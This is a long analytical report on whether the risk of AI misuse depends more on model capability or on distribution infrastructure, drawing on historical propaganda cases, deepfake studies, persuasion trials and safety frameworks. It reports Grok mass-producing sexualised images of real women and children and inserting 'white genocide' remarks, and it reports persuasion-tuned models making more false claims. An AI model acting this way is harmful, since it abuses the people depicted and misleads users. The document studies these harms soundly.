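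On 12 February 1949 Radio Quito, in Ecuador's capital, broadcast its adaptation of Welles's play. The original script may have burned with the station, but *Los restos de la memoria* (Rodrigo-Mendizábal, 2021) recovers part of it from a 1982 novel by the broadcast's director, Leonardo Páez. Just after nine in the evening, an announcer interrupted a concert by a popular duo with the first of several bulletins, which were separated by advertisements for an orange drink. An actor posing as a government minister promised resistance but admitted that the country's weapons were no match for the enemy's. Páez played a reporter who described the Martian machines until one killed him.

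When listeners learned the truth, a crowd attacked and set fire to the building that the station shared with its parent newspaper, El Comercio. *Ecuador Mob Kills 6 After Radio Fright* (1949), an Associated Press report in the Herald-Journal, listed at least six dead, 15 injured and more than $350,000 in damage. Rodrigo-Mendizábal also gives six deaths, but Time magazine reported 15, possibly by confusing the dead with the injured. Time also reported that some police and soldiers had gone to a suburb to fight the Martians, which may have delayed the rescue.

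Listeners in both countries heard much the same story through the same medium, so the distribution technology cannot explain why people died only in Ecuador. Rodrigo-Mendizábal suggests two reasons. The news-bulletin format was new to listeners in Quito, and many of them remembered a real invasion. Peru had attacked in 1941, and Ecuador had lost much of its Amazonian territory in the settlement. The script also referred to "black hours" when Ecuador's ammunition had not fitted its rifles.

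The format is a weak explanation. According to the BBC, the American play was convincing because months of war scares in Europe had made its audience used to news interrupting programmes. An explanation that relies on familiarity in one country and novelty in the other doesn't explain very much. The memory of the war is more plausible, but it mainly accounts for the fear, whereas the deaths came from anger at the deception and from a crowd that could reach the people responsible.

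An assessor surveying Ecuador's channels, broadcasting rules and emergency services in 1949 might have noticed that few police were available, but the survey would not have included the country's recent military defeat. The same script could be harmless or deadly depending on its setting, but some of what made the difference is not normally considered infrastructure.

The Miami Herald cites a Newsweek article reporting that a 1944 Chilean version of *The War of the Worlds* panicked thousands and gave an electrician a fatal heart attack. Given what historians found about the 1938 broadcast, contemporary reports of this kind need support from other evidence. For Quito, that evidence includes a burned building and criminal charges.

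### One forged text, two newspapers

*The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* is a useful test of the effect of distribution because the text stayed largely the same while its circulation changed. Its forgers presented it as the record of a secret Jewish plan to rule the world. Pavel Krushevan serialised it in 1903 in Znamya, his St Petersburg newspaper. In 1920 Henry Ford's weekly paper, the Dearborn Independent, began a series of 91 articles that drew on it. Ford pressed his car dealers to sell subscriptions, and the paper's circulation eventually rose to several hundred thousand.

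The American campaign had the wider reach, but the worst violence took place in the Russian Empire and the lands where civil war followed its collapse. In April 1903, four months before the first instalment of the *Protocols*, rioters in Kishinev killed 49 Jews after another of Krushevan's newspapers had spread accusations of ritual murder. During the civil war, anti-Bolshevik officers circulated the *Protocols* among their troops, as the historian Norman Cohn describes in *Warrant for Genocide* (1967). Soldiers from several armies murdered tens of thousands of Jews in those years.

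The text therefore reached fewer people in Russia, but those it reached included armed men whom no court was likely to punish. American Jews faced widespread discrimination, which Ford's articles encouraged, but they could rely on the law far more than Russian Jews could. Ford apologised in 1927 after a Jewish lawyer, Aaron Sapiro, sued him for libel. The Times of London had shown in August 1921 that the forgers copied much of the text from a French political satire of 1864, but Ford's series continued into the following year.

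The violence the *Protocols* added in Russia is hard to estimate, because pogroms had a long history there and the civil war gave people other motives. Ford's distribution of the *Protocols* may have done its worst damage outside the United States. His articles came out as a book in German, and Baldur von Schirach, the leader of the Hitler Youth, testified at Nuremberg that reading it had made him an antisemite, though as a defendant he had an obvious reason to blame an American. Still, an assessment of Ford's paper limited to its own readers over a year or two would have missed any such influence abroad.

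### Two false reports of explosions

On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Share prices fell at once and recovered within minutes. On 22 May 2023, an AI-made picture of smoke rising beside the Pentagon spread on the same platform. Its main sources were much less credible than the AP account, and included an account with a paid verification mark that posed as a Bloomberg news feed.

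| | White House message, 2013 | Pentagon image, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What people saw | One typed sentence | A realistic picture with a short caption |
| Where it came from | The real account of a major news agency | Accounts with little standing |
| Fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies | About 0.9% | About 0.3% |
| Paper loss at the lowest point | $136.5 billion | Roughly $100 billion |

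Anybody could have typed the sentence, but the hackers needed the agency's account and investors who trusted it. The 2023 picture came from a much more advanced tool but moved the market about a third as far in percentage terms. Of the four pairs, this one most directly supports the idea that how content reaches people matters more than how it is produced.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The dollar losses were fairly close because the American stock market had more than doubled in value between the two hoaxes. An injured president is much bigger news than smoke near an office building, and traders in 2023 could remember the earlier hoax. Local officials also denied the Pentagon story quickly. The market can fall 0.3 per cent on an ordinary morning, so the picture may not have caused all of the drop.

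Even the larger fall is hard to explain in detail. Karppi and Crawford, who give the $136.5 billion figure in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* (2016), warn that the event's speed and the secrecy of trading programs make it difficult to establish what caused what.

### Radio under new management

Comparing places within one country avoids some of these problems. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) does this for the years in which German democracy collapsed. Whether a district could receive radio depended partly on geography that had nothing to do with its politics. If the Nazi vote grew differently in otherwise similar districts with and without reception, radio was a likely cause.

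While Germany's democratic government controlled political broadcasting, radio news had an anti-Nazi slant, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with radio. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the stations switched to Nazi propaganda before the election of 5 March. An earlier version of the paper, by Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues, reports that radio's effect since 1930 was "fully undone in just one month". Radio later helped the party recruit members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

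Much else changed in early 1933, including the arrest of the Nazis' opponents. But those changes affected districts with and without radio, so they cannot easily explain why the gap between the two reversed, unless the terror was systematically worse where reception was better. The German study is therefore much stronger evidence than any comparison of single episodes.

A list of technical facts can also miss the danger. Germany had practically the same transmitters and listeners in March 1933 as in December 1932, so an index based on reach would have stayed level while the political effect of radio reversed. The important change was in who decided what went on air. This is part of platform structure, and it could change faster than most organisations repeat a risk assessment.

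Listeners' existing beliefs mattered too. Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism, and backfired in places without one. An average effect for the whole country would have hidden both results. The method compares districts rather than individuals, and it cannot show how Germany would have voted if radio had never existed.

David Yanagizawa-Drott used a similar design in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) to study the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The radio station RTLM urged its listeners to attack the Tutsi minority, but Rwanda's hills blocked the signal to some villages and not to their neighbours. Yanagizawa-Drott compared how many people from each village were later prosecuted for the violence. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10 per cent of the total, to the broadcasts. The effect on militia violence was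 larger in neighbouring villages than the direct effect in villages that could hear the station.

The political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the common belief that hate radio drove the genocide. In *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), he examined where and when the station could be heard, studied its broadcasts and interviewed perpetrators. He concluded that radio was not a primary cause and that its effects depended on the violence already under way. Gordon Danning's *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018) criticised the statistical estimate directly. Danning argues that researchers need evidence of who actually listened, since a reception map shows only who could have.

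Prosecutions are also an imperfect measure of crimes, since some communities may have pursued suspects more thoroughly than others. Hills that block a signal can also slow a militia, so the estimate depends on how well the statistical controls account for roads and terrain.

The 10 per cent estimate and Straus's conclusion are compatible. If radio accounted for a tenth of the participation, nine-tenths had other causes, including the army, the militias and the local officials who organised the killing. Even a tenth of the participation in a genocide is an enormous harm, but the estimate comes from a country where armed groups were ready to act on what they heard, so it can't be assumed to hold in a peaceful one.

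### The cases nobody remembers

The individual episodes are all famous, so they are a poor sample. A forged photograph that fools no one rarely gets into an archive, so historians know of many successful fakes and few failed ones. Anyone who picks two episodes to make a point about distribution also already knows how both ended.

The 1938 War of the Worlds broadcast became famous partly because textbooks mistakenly presented it for decades as proof that radio could panic a nation. In 1960, a researcher comparing the reactions in the United States and Ecuador would probably have found them much alike and drawn the opposite lesson from the one historians draw now.

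Even if the facts in each case are right, the cases do not consistently show that a faster or larger channel does more harm. The *Protocols* had more readers in the United States, but more violence surrounded them in Russia. Radio carried the Martian invasion story in both New Jersey and Quito, so the medium alone cannot explain any difference in harm. In the two market scares, a trusted account seems to have mattered more than a realistic picture, while the effect of the Kerry photograph is unknown. These episodes are good evidence that harm depends on the setting, but rather weak evidence for any index that measures the setting by reach alone.

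### Whether cheap fakes are a new problem

In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, Britt Paris and Joan Donovan argue that successful deception never required advanced technology. They coined the term "cheap fakes" for deceptive pictures, sound and video made with simple software or none at all, such as by hiring a lookalike, slowing a recording down or putting a false caption on a real one. They think social media lets both cheap fakes and deepfakes (videos altered by machine learning) spread faster, and that a purely technical solution would fail because people and institutions decide what counts as evidence.

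The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote also stresses continuity. In 1869 a New York court tried William Mumler for selling portraits with translucent ghosts, and the showman P. T. Barnum produced a fake ghost picture of himself to show how easily such pictures could be faked. The judge let Mumler go for lack of proof. A newspaper columnist asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" *The philosophy of deepfakes* (2023), a University of Leeds summary of Habgood-Coote's research, cites this case and the toy boats that film-makers used to stage naval battles in 1898. Habgood-Coote concludes that deepfakes are mainly a social problem and that the panic about them is unjustified.

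Part of that argument is out of date. Habgood-Coote said in 2023 that making a convincing deepfake took considerable expertise, many pictures of the target and a lot of computing power. Widely available AI tools now require very little of any of these. The historical part of the argument does not depend on how hard deepfakes are to make.

Regina Rini, another philosopher, takes the opposing view. She argues that people can check a witness's account against a video without having to trust whoever filmed it, and that the possibility of being caught on camera discourages lying. If realistic fakes became common, a video would be only as trustworthy as the person who supplied it.

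The Cardiff University essay responds with a precedent from American newspapers, whose editors routinely altered news photographs in the 1880s and 1890s. "Everybody fakes", a photography magazine's editor wrote in 1898. Readers did not abandon photographs. The historian Andie Tucher describes how photographers argued about what was acceptable and developed the professional standards of photojournalism. The essay recommends building similar norms against realistic deepfakes.

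This is a good answer to the prediction that all trust in recordings must collapse, but it is less convincing as a guide to what will work next. A newspaper had an address, a reputation and employees it could dismiss. PetaPixel's *AI Empowers Fake Photos and Disinformation in Ways Photoshop Never Could* points out that news photographers who broke the rules generally lost their careers, while an anonymous user risks a warning label or, at worst, a banned account. The old norms worked partly because fairly few publishers controlled distribution.

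The Cardiff essay's history emphasises social practice, but the essay also proposes a control on production, which is to undermine the practical knowledge people need to make realistic deepfakes. That would restrict a capability, and it could work only while the skill was scarce, because undermining people's knowledge would achieve little once a developer had put the skill into a model that anyone could download.

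Gavin Wilde, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, focuses on institutions. The subtitle of his paper *Pyrite or Panic?* includes the phrase "the Institutional Backstop", and *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025) discusses how law and policy could focus less on the technology. The closest historical parallel is Sapiro's lawsuit, which did more to stop Ford than exposing the forgery had. But a lawsuit requires an identifiable defendant, and Ford was easy to find.

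PetaPixel's main objection to the comparison with Photoshop is scale. A good composite used to take source photographs, skill and time, so fakes were the exception. A person with an image generator can make a fake in seconds by typing a description. The article concludes that people can no longer assume a realistic picture is real, and that proving a picture is real takes far more effort than faking one.

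A tool that makes fakes easier to produce matters more if production used to be a large share of the work. Butler's supporters would have gained almost nothing from an image generator, because making the picture was a trivial part of a job that involved half a million newspapers. The older cases cannot show whether a flood of fakes in modern feeds deceives more people than a few good ones.

Lower costs make a much bigger difference to attacks on private individuals. The Evening Graphic needed sets, actors and a paying audience, so it faked pictures of people already involved in public scandals. Convincing video manipulation was even more expensive until an anonymous programmer released free face-swapping software in 2018. In December 2020 the fraud-detection firm Sensity found 85,047 deepfake videos online, about twice as many as six months earlier. Well over 90 per cent of deepfake videos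 were pornographic, and most of their targets were women.

One of those women was Noelle Martin, an Australian law graduate who had campaigned against online harassment. She believed the maker wanted to shame her into stopping. As Habgood-Coote argues, such a video can hurt its target even if no viewer thinks it is real, and misogyny is much older than the software. But misogynists in 1925 could not have made a convincing fake film of any woman they chose. Free software made this possible, and a video does not need a large audience to humiliate someone.

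## Synthetic media and persuasion: is production or distribution the limit?

A deceiver who uses synthetic media (pictures, sound, video or text generated or altered by machine) has to make the material and then get it to people who might believe it. If reaching those people is the harder part, a better generator adds little harm, and an assessor should look at the platforms that distribute the material. If deceivers mostly lack convincing material, every improvement in the models adds to the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued since 2023 that distribution is the main limit, and they have the most evidence for this in political disinformation.

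### The deepfakes of 2024

Before the 2024 elections, the World Economic Forum called misinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was amplifying it. Kapoor and Narayanan later reviewed all 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections that WIRED magazine had collected. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they report that 39 involved no intent to deceive. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

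For the other 39, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. The cost never exceeded a few hundred dollars. One of the best-known cases was a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The call was a fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it about as easily. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million, and its rules on such calls apply whether or not the caller uses AI.

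The News Literacy Project found seven times as many cheap fakes (media manipulated without AI) as AI fakes in misinformation about the American election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to demand. They argue that people will accept a crude fake if they already agree with its message and reject even a good one if they don't, so extra fakes mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans. They think this explanation applies best to close races in polarised countries, where voters already get all the misinformation they want.

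The cost estimates are incomplete because they cover only one item at a time. A few hundred dollars is little for one video, but a thousand different videos would cost a campaign hundreds of thousands of dollars without AI and very little with it. The list also includes only fakes that somebody noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may be incomplete, and a list begun a few months earlier, covering deepfakes from the same elections, has 133 entries.

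*Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes the choice between production and distribution, criticising explanations based on quality, cost and distribution as too focused on technology. It cites Kapoor and Narayanan's work as an example. It finds that social context is a key limit on whether content resonates or spreads. It also finds that creators such as influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote somebody, because a hidden attack could bring lawsuits or damage their reputations. If that is right, a survey of distribution channels alone would miss much of what limits the harm.

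### What a million views are worth

Newer evidence comes from Britain, after AI tools had two more years to improve. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 items that the charity Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026. They asked whether each item would give people a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believed it to cause some specific harm, and whether those people could act on it and had a motive to.

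They found that 46 of the items had the potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as fraud, abuse or public disorder. The other 66 had little or none, for four reasons.

| Why the item had little potential for harm | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It was wrong only in detail | 17 | A picture of Nicolás Maduro in American custody, when he really was in custody |
| The subject had no consequences | 19 | A picture of a sports car untouched by the Los Angeles fires |
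| Too few people believed it | 24 | A video of a cruise ship dumping sewage, which most commenters recognised as fake |
| Believers had no means or motive to act | 6 | A video of a hurricane, believed mainly by people outside its path |

View counts were a poor guide to harm. Of the 112 items, 22 had at least a million views, and more than half of those had little or no potential to do harm. The cruise ship video had 1.8 million views. A fake video of George Freeman, a Conservative MP, announcing his defection to another party had only about 2,000, yet it came up at Prime Minister's Questions in the House of Commons. An index based on reach would have ranked the cruise ship video far above the Freeman video.

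These results support the infrastructure view only if infrastructure includes audiences as well as channels. They also concern potential harms, which Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues don't claim happened, and there was no matching set of fakes made without AI for comparison. Full Fact chose the items because they seemed worth checking, with a bias towards Meta's platforms, and was certain in only 33 cases that AI had played a part.

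Fraud may depend more on the quality of the fake. Kapoor and Narayanan set aside four scams in their data partly because a more sophisticated video could convince more victims. But fraudsters also need distribution, and many buy it. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission reported in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* that Facebook and Instagram had shown millions of scam advertisements billions of times in the EU. Some used AI to impersonate public figures who had supposedly grown rich from an investment. The Commission wants Meta to verify its advertisers' identities, which would hinder these scams however good the impersonations become. Meta can still contest the findings.

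### A generator inside a social network

The British data contain no faked sexual images of real people, but a large natural experiment on these took place on X, Elon Musk's social network. Apps for undressing people in photographs had existed since around 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. In late December 2025, Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot, Grok, a new feature for altering pictures, and people used it on a mass scale to undress women and children, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. Grok has its own account on X, so a user could ask it to alter somebody's photograph and the account would post the result publicly.

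On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. It posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

Three groups estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual. AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* on 5 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, based its estimate on a random sample, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the figures behind that estimate.

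| Source | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 12,995 were sexualised, or about 3 million in 11 days; 101 showed children, or about 23,000 |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |

The CCDH counted swimwear as sexual, and a different definition would change its totals. It also didn't look at what users had asked for. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the estimate therefore mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who do not exist, so nobody knows how many victims there were. One of the largest older forums for such material held 43,000 deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Videos are harder to make than pictures, and these were probably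 more explicit, but the Grok estimate is about 70 times as large.

The fourteenfold rise reflects the new feature, Musk's publicity and how rarely Grok refused. It cannot measure the effect of putting a generator inside a social network, because Grok's account was already on X during the nine quieter days. The comparison with the older forum is better evidence of the platform's effect, though rougher. On X, users did not have to find a specialist site, and the picture could appear under the victim's own post, where people who knew her would see it.

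On 8 or 9 January, X limited image creation by the Grok account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week it stopped the account from showing real people in revealing clothing. The account then ignored most requests for bikinis, although it still produced leotards, and Grok's separate app and website went on making sexual images in private. Grok's ability had hardly changed, but the public harm depended on who could use it and where the images appeared.

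So the danger came largely from the setting, while the most effective remedies were limits on what people could generate. X also promised to take down abusive posts, but removing pictures after publication would have been slow, with several hundred thousand new ones a day. In this case one company ran both the channel and the model, so it could act wherever was easier.

Neither kind of assessment gave a warning. A capability threshold would not have caught the feature, because the skill was years old and could not cause the mass deaths or huge financial losses that the companies' frameworks cover. The EU's Digital Services Act required X to assess the risks of its platform. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material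 as low risk. An infrastructure assessment has to include the models built into a platform.

Regulators have moved slowly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 and can fine the company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Ofcom had not reached even a provisional finding by 14 October, when it announced that it would concentrate on X's duties to protect people from illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests in which Grok still made sexualised images of people after users said the subjects did not consent.

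The EU's ban on nudification apps applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Fines can reach €35 million, and the Commission was already asking Google, Apple and Meta how the apps reach users through their platforms, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. The next day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU, as NewsIreland.EU reported in *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online*. Because there are so many producers, some of them anonymous, even a ban on production relies on distributors to enforce it.

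### Changing the channel on purpose

Deliberate changes to a platform are better evidence than scandals. In 2018, after rumours spread on WhatsApp led to lynchings in India, the company limited users there to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. It extended the limit worldwide in 2019. In April 2020 it cut the limit to one chat for messages that had already passed through a chain of at least five people, and it reported that the number of such messages then fell by 70 per cent.

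That figure measures forwarding. It does not measure how many of the lost messages were false or what anybody believed. Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated the five-chat limit with data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The limit slowed the spread of messages considerably but did not stop highly contagious content from spreading through the network. A delay can help a lot when a mob is forming, but it does little against a false vaccine claim that can circulate for months.

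Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues tested whether reducing people's exposure to false rumours changes what they believe. Before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, they paid WhatsApp users to stop receiving pictures and videos automatically. *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (2025) reports that these users saw far fewer of the false rumours in circulation, but became no better at telling true claims from false ones and no less polarised.

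Experiments on Facebook had already produced similar results. Around the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues studied more than 23,000 consenting users, giving some a chronological feed and leaving the others with their usual ranked one. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023) reports that the chronological feed had large effects on what people saw. Users spent less time on the platform and saw less abuse, but they saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. After three months, their political attitudes had not measurably changed. Two companion experiments, one removing reshared posts and the other reducing content from like-minded sources, did not change attitudes either.

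This result is awkward for the infrastructure view, which treats distribution as important. Its supporters have two replies. First, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed in the comparison contained less misinformation than usual. Second, an experiment on individuals cannot show what would happen if a platform changed everybody's feed at once, since politicians and publishers would then have reason to write different posts. These replies explain why the experiment might not have detected an effect, but they don't show that one exists.

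More recent experiments on X did find effects. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign, using a browser extension that did not need X's permission. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, and the extension moved them up or down. People who saw fewer of these posts became about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more became about two points colder. This experiment changed only the ranking of these posts, whereas switching off a whole algorithm changes many things at once.

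*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026) tested X's ranking algorithm on about 5,000 American users over seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from a chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several issues, including the war in Ukraine. People who switched the other way did not move back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after leaving it. This may help explain the null result on Facebook, where users had used the algorithm for years before the researchers turned it off.

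The strongest support for the distribution view is *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (2024), the study behind the claim about vaccine posts that Narayanan and Kapoor cited in 2024. Allen, Watts and Rand estimated a post's total effect by multiplying its effect per viewer by its number of viewers. To find the effect per viewer, they showed headlines to volunteers, asked whether they intended to get vaccinated, and used the answers to predict the effect of other posts. The viewer numbers came from Facebook's data on 13,206 popular links from early 2021.

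Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced vaccination intentions more per viewer than misleading but unflagged posts did. But the flagged posts had only 8.7 million views, or 0.3 per cent of the views of vaccine-related links. A single accurate Chicago Tribune headline, about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, had nearly 55 million. Allen and colleagues estimated that misleading but unflagged content lowered the average user's intention to get vaccinated by 2.28 percentage points, while flagged posts lowered it by 0.05. The calculation assumes that effects measured in a survey add up in the same way on a real feed, but a moderate error would not close so wide a gap.

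Flagged posts probably had few viewers partly because Facebook shows people less of what fact-checkers rate as false. The 46-fold difference may therefore reflect a distribution safeguard that reduced the reach of flagged posts but could not limit unflagged ones. None of this harm required any improvement in AI.

### Experiments on persuasive models

A chatbot can argue, answer objections and keep going, whereas a fake picture only presents one false fact. Trials of this ability are the best evidence for the other side. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest, which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, and a model then tried to change their minds in a conversation of about nine minutes.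 The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| A conversation in place of a 200-word message | 41 to 52% stronger |
| Extra training aimed at persuasion | Up to 51% stronger |
| Better instructions | Up to 27% stronger |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | About 1.6 points more |
| Arguments tailored to the individual | Less than 1 point more |

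The most effective instruction to the model was to fill its arguments with facts and evidence. When the researchers combined the best methods, a conversation moved people's views by almost 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they had disagreed at first. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of an ordinary conversation remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also made more of their claims false.

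Capability matters, but training compute is a poor way to track it. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released several months apart, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in training compute. A small, freely downloadable model trained for persuasion was about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A developer could therefore test a model honestly, find that it isn't unusually persuasive and publish its weights, and a political consultant could then train it to be much more persuasive.

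In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported one of the presidential candidates. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposing voters by around ten points. American voters may have been harder to shift because they already knew a lot about the candidates.

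All these participants had agreed to take part and were usually paid, so the researchers did not have to attract an audience. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025), by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, considers persuasion without a recruited audience. It separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. In experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had been exposed to them. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading each voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they thought a campaign could expand its advertising far more easily than its use of chatbots, because few voters want to spend ten minutes arguing with one.

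Distribution is therefore still the limit for an outside campaign. A more persuasive model lowers the cost of persuading each person, but the campaign still has to find the audience, and the platforms and phone companies that carry its invitations can obstruct them.

### When the model is the channel

More than a billion people now talk to AI models, often for advice or explanations. Whoever decides how a popular chatbot answers can reach its users without buying advertisements, building a following or getting past a platform's moderators.

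Suppose a campaign pays 10,000 people to talk to a chatbot that changes one mind in ten, gaining 1,000 votes. If 100 million people ask a popular assistant about the same election, a slant that changes one mind in 100,000 gains just as many. No trial of a practical size could detect an effect that small. Current persuasion tests measure how far a model can move people when it is told to try, which is appropriate for assessing the campaign's chatbot but probably not the assistant.

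Such a slant could come from training or from the standing instructions a company gives its model, and it need not be deliberate. In May 2025 Grok began inserting remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The slant was so crude that users noticed within hours. The case resembles German radio in early 1933 in that somebody changed the content while the equipment and the audience stayed the same.

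People can argue with a chatbot, ask it for the opposing case or switch to a competitor, and German listeners could do little of that. Competition between assistants therefore protects users, as do outside tests that put the same political questions to every model. But fact-checkers cannot find a false claim made in a private conversation, whereas researchers and opponents can at least see a false post on a social network.

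Laws written for older channels can miss chatbots. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography, which leaves many chatbots partly or entirely outside the law. Ofcom could investigate the Grok pictures because they appeared on X.

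When a model reaches its audience directly, assessors mostly don't have to choose between indexing to capability and indexing to infrastructure, because one company controls both the model's persuasive ability and its reach, and has data on both. That company could reasonably face stricter checks on political bias as the model's audience grows, even if the model stays the same.

### Why two companies chose differently

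OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached opposite decisions about persuasion from much the same evidence. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. The company rated GPT-4o a borderline medium risk for persuasion, higher than in any other category. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework.

OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework mainly because it did not fit the new criteria for severe harm. Opinions usually shift gradually, and the shifts do harm only through what people later do. OpenAI left the problem to its rules for users, which forbid political manipulation, and to the staff who investigate influence campaigns. It also pointed to its work on standards for recording where content came from. In effect, OpenAI accepted the infrastructure view for persuasion while keeping a capability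 index for everything else in its framework.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of interactions with the model, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. No trial so far has come close to showing harm on that scale.

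OpenAI's argument works well for the fakes of 2024, which were cheap to make without AI and needed somebody else's channel to reach an audience, but less well for conversations with chatbots. A label that records a picture's origin helps a viewer who might mistake the picture for a photograph, but a person talking to a chatbot already knows the words come from a machine. Gallegos and colleagues found in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) that telling people a policy argument was AI-generated made little difference to how much it persuaded them.

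Google DeepMind's threshold covers the interactions that such labels cannot help with, and it gives the company a reason to keep measuring. But only large changes in the people who talk to a model would meet it, so a small slant that reached hundreds of millions of users could stay below the threshold indefinitely.

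## Cyberattacks and biological weapons: can defences outside the model keep up?

People can prepare for cyberattacks and biological weapons more deliberately than for propaganda. A software company can fix a flaw, and a firm that makes DNA to order can check what it is selling and to whom. Supporters of an infrastructure index expect such defences to offset much of the danger from more capable models, while supporters of a capability index doubt that anyone can build them fast enough. The two sides disagree largely about how long a dangerous ability stays with a few careful companies and how long the defence against it takes to put in place.

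### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the first of these periods an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It lasts from when the best models acquire an ability until models available to anyone have it too. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

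Like Bernardi and colleagues, Toner starts from the falling cost of matching a fixed level of performance, so a rule against a fixed ability has to cover more people every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks trying indefinitely to keep dangerous models from spreading would be ineffective and oppressive.

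In its simplest form, the buffer is

buffer = date when the ability becomes widely available − date when defenders can foresee it

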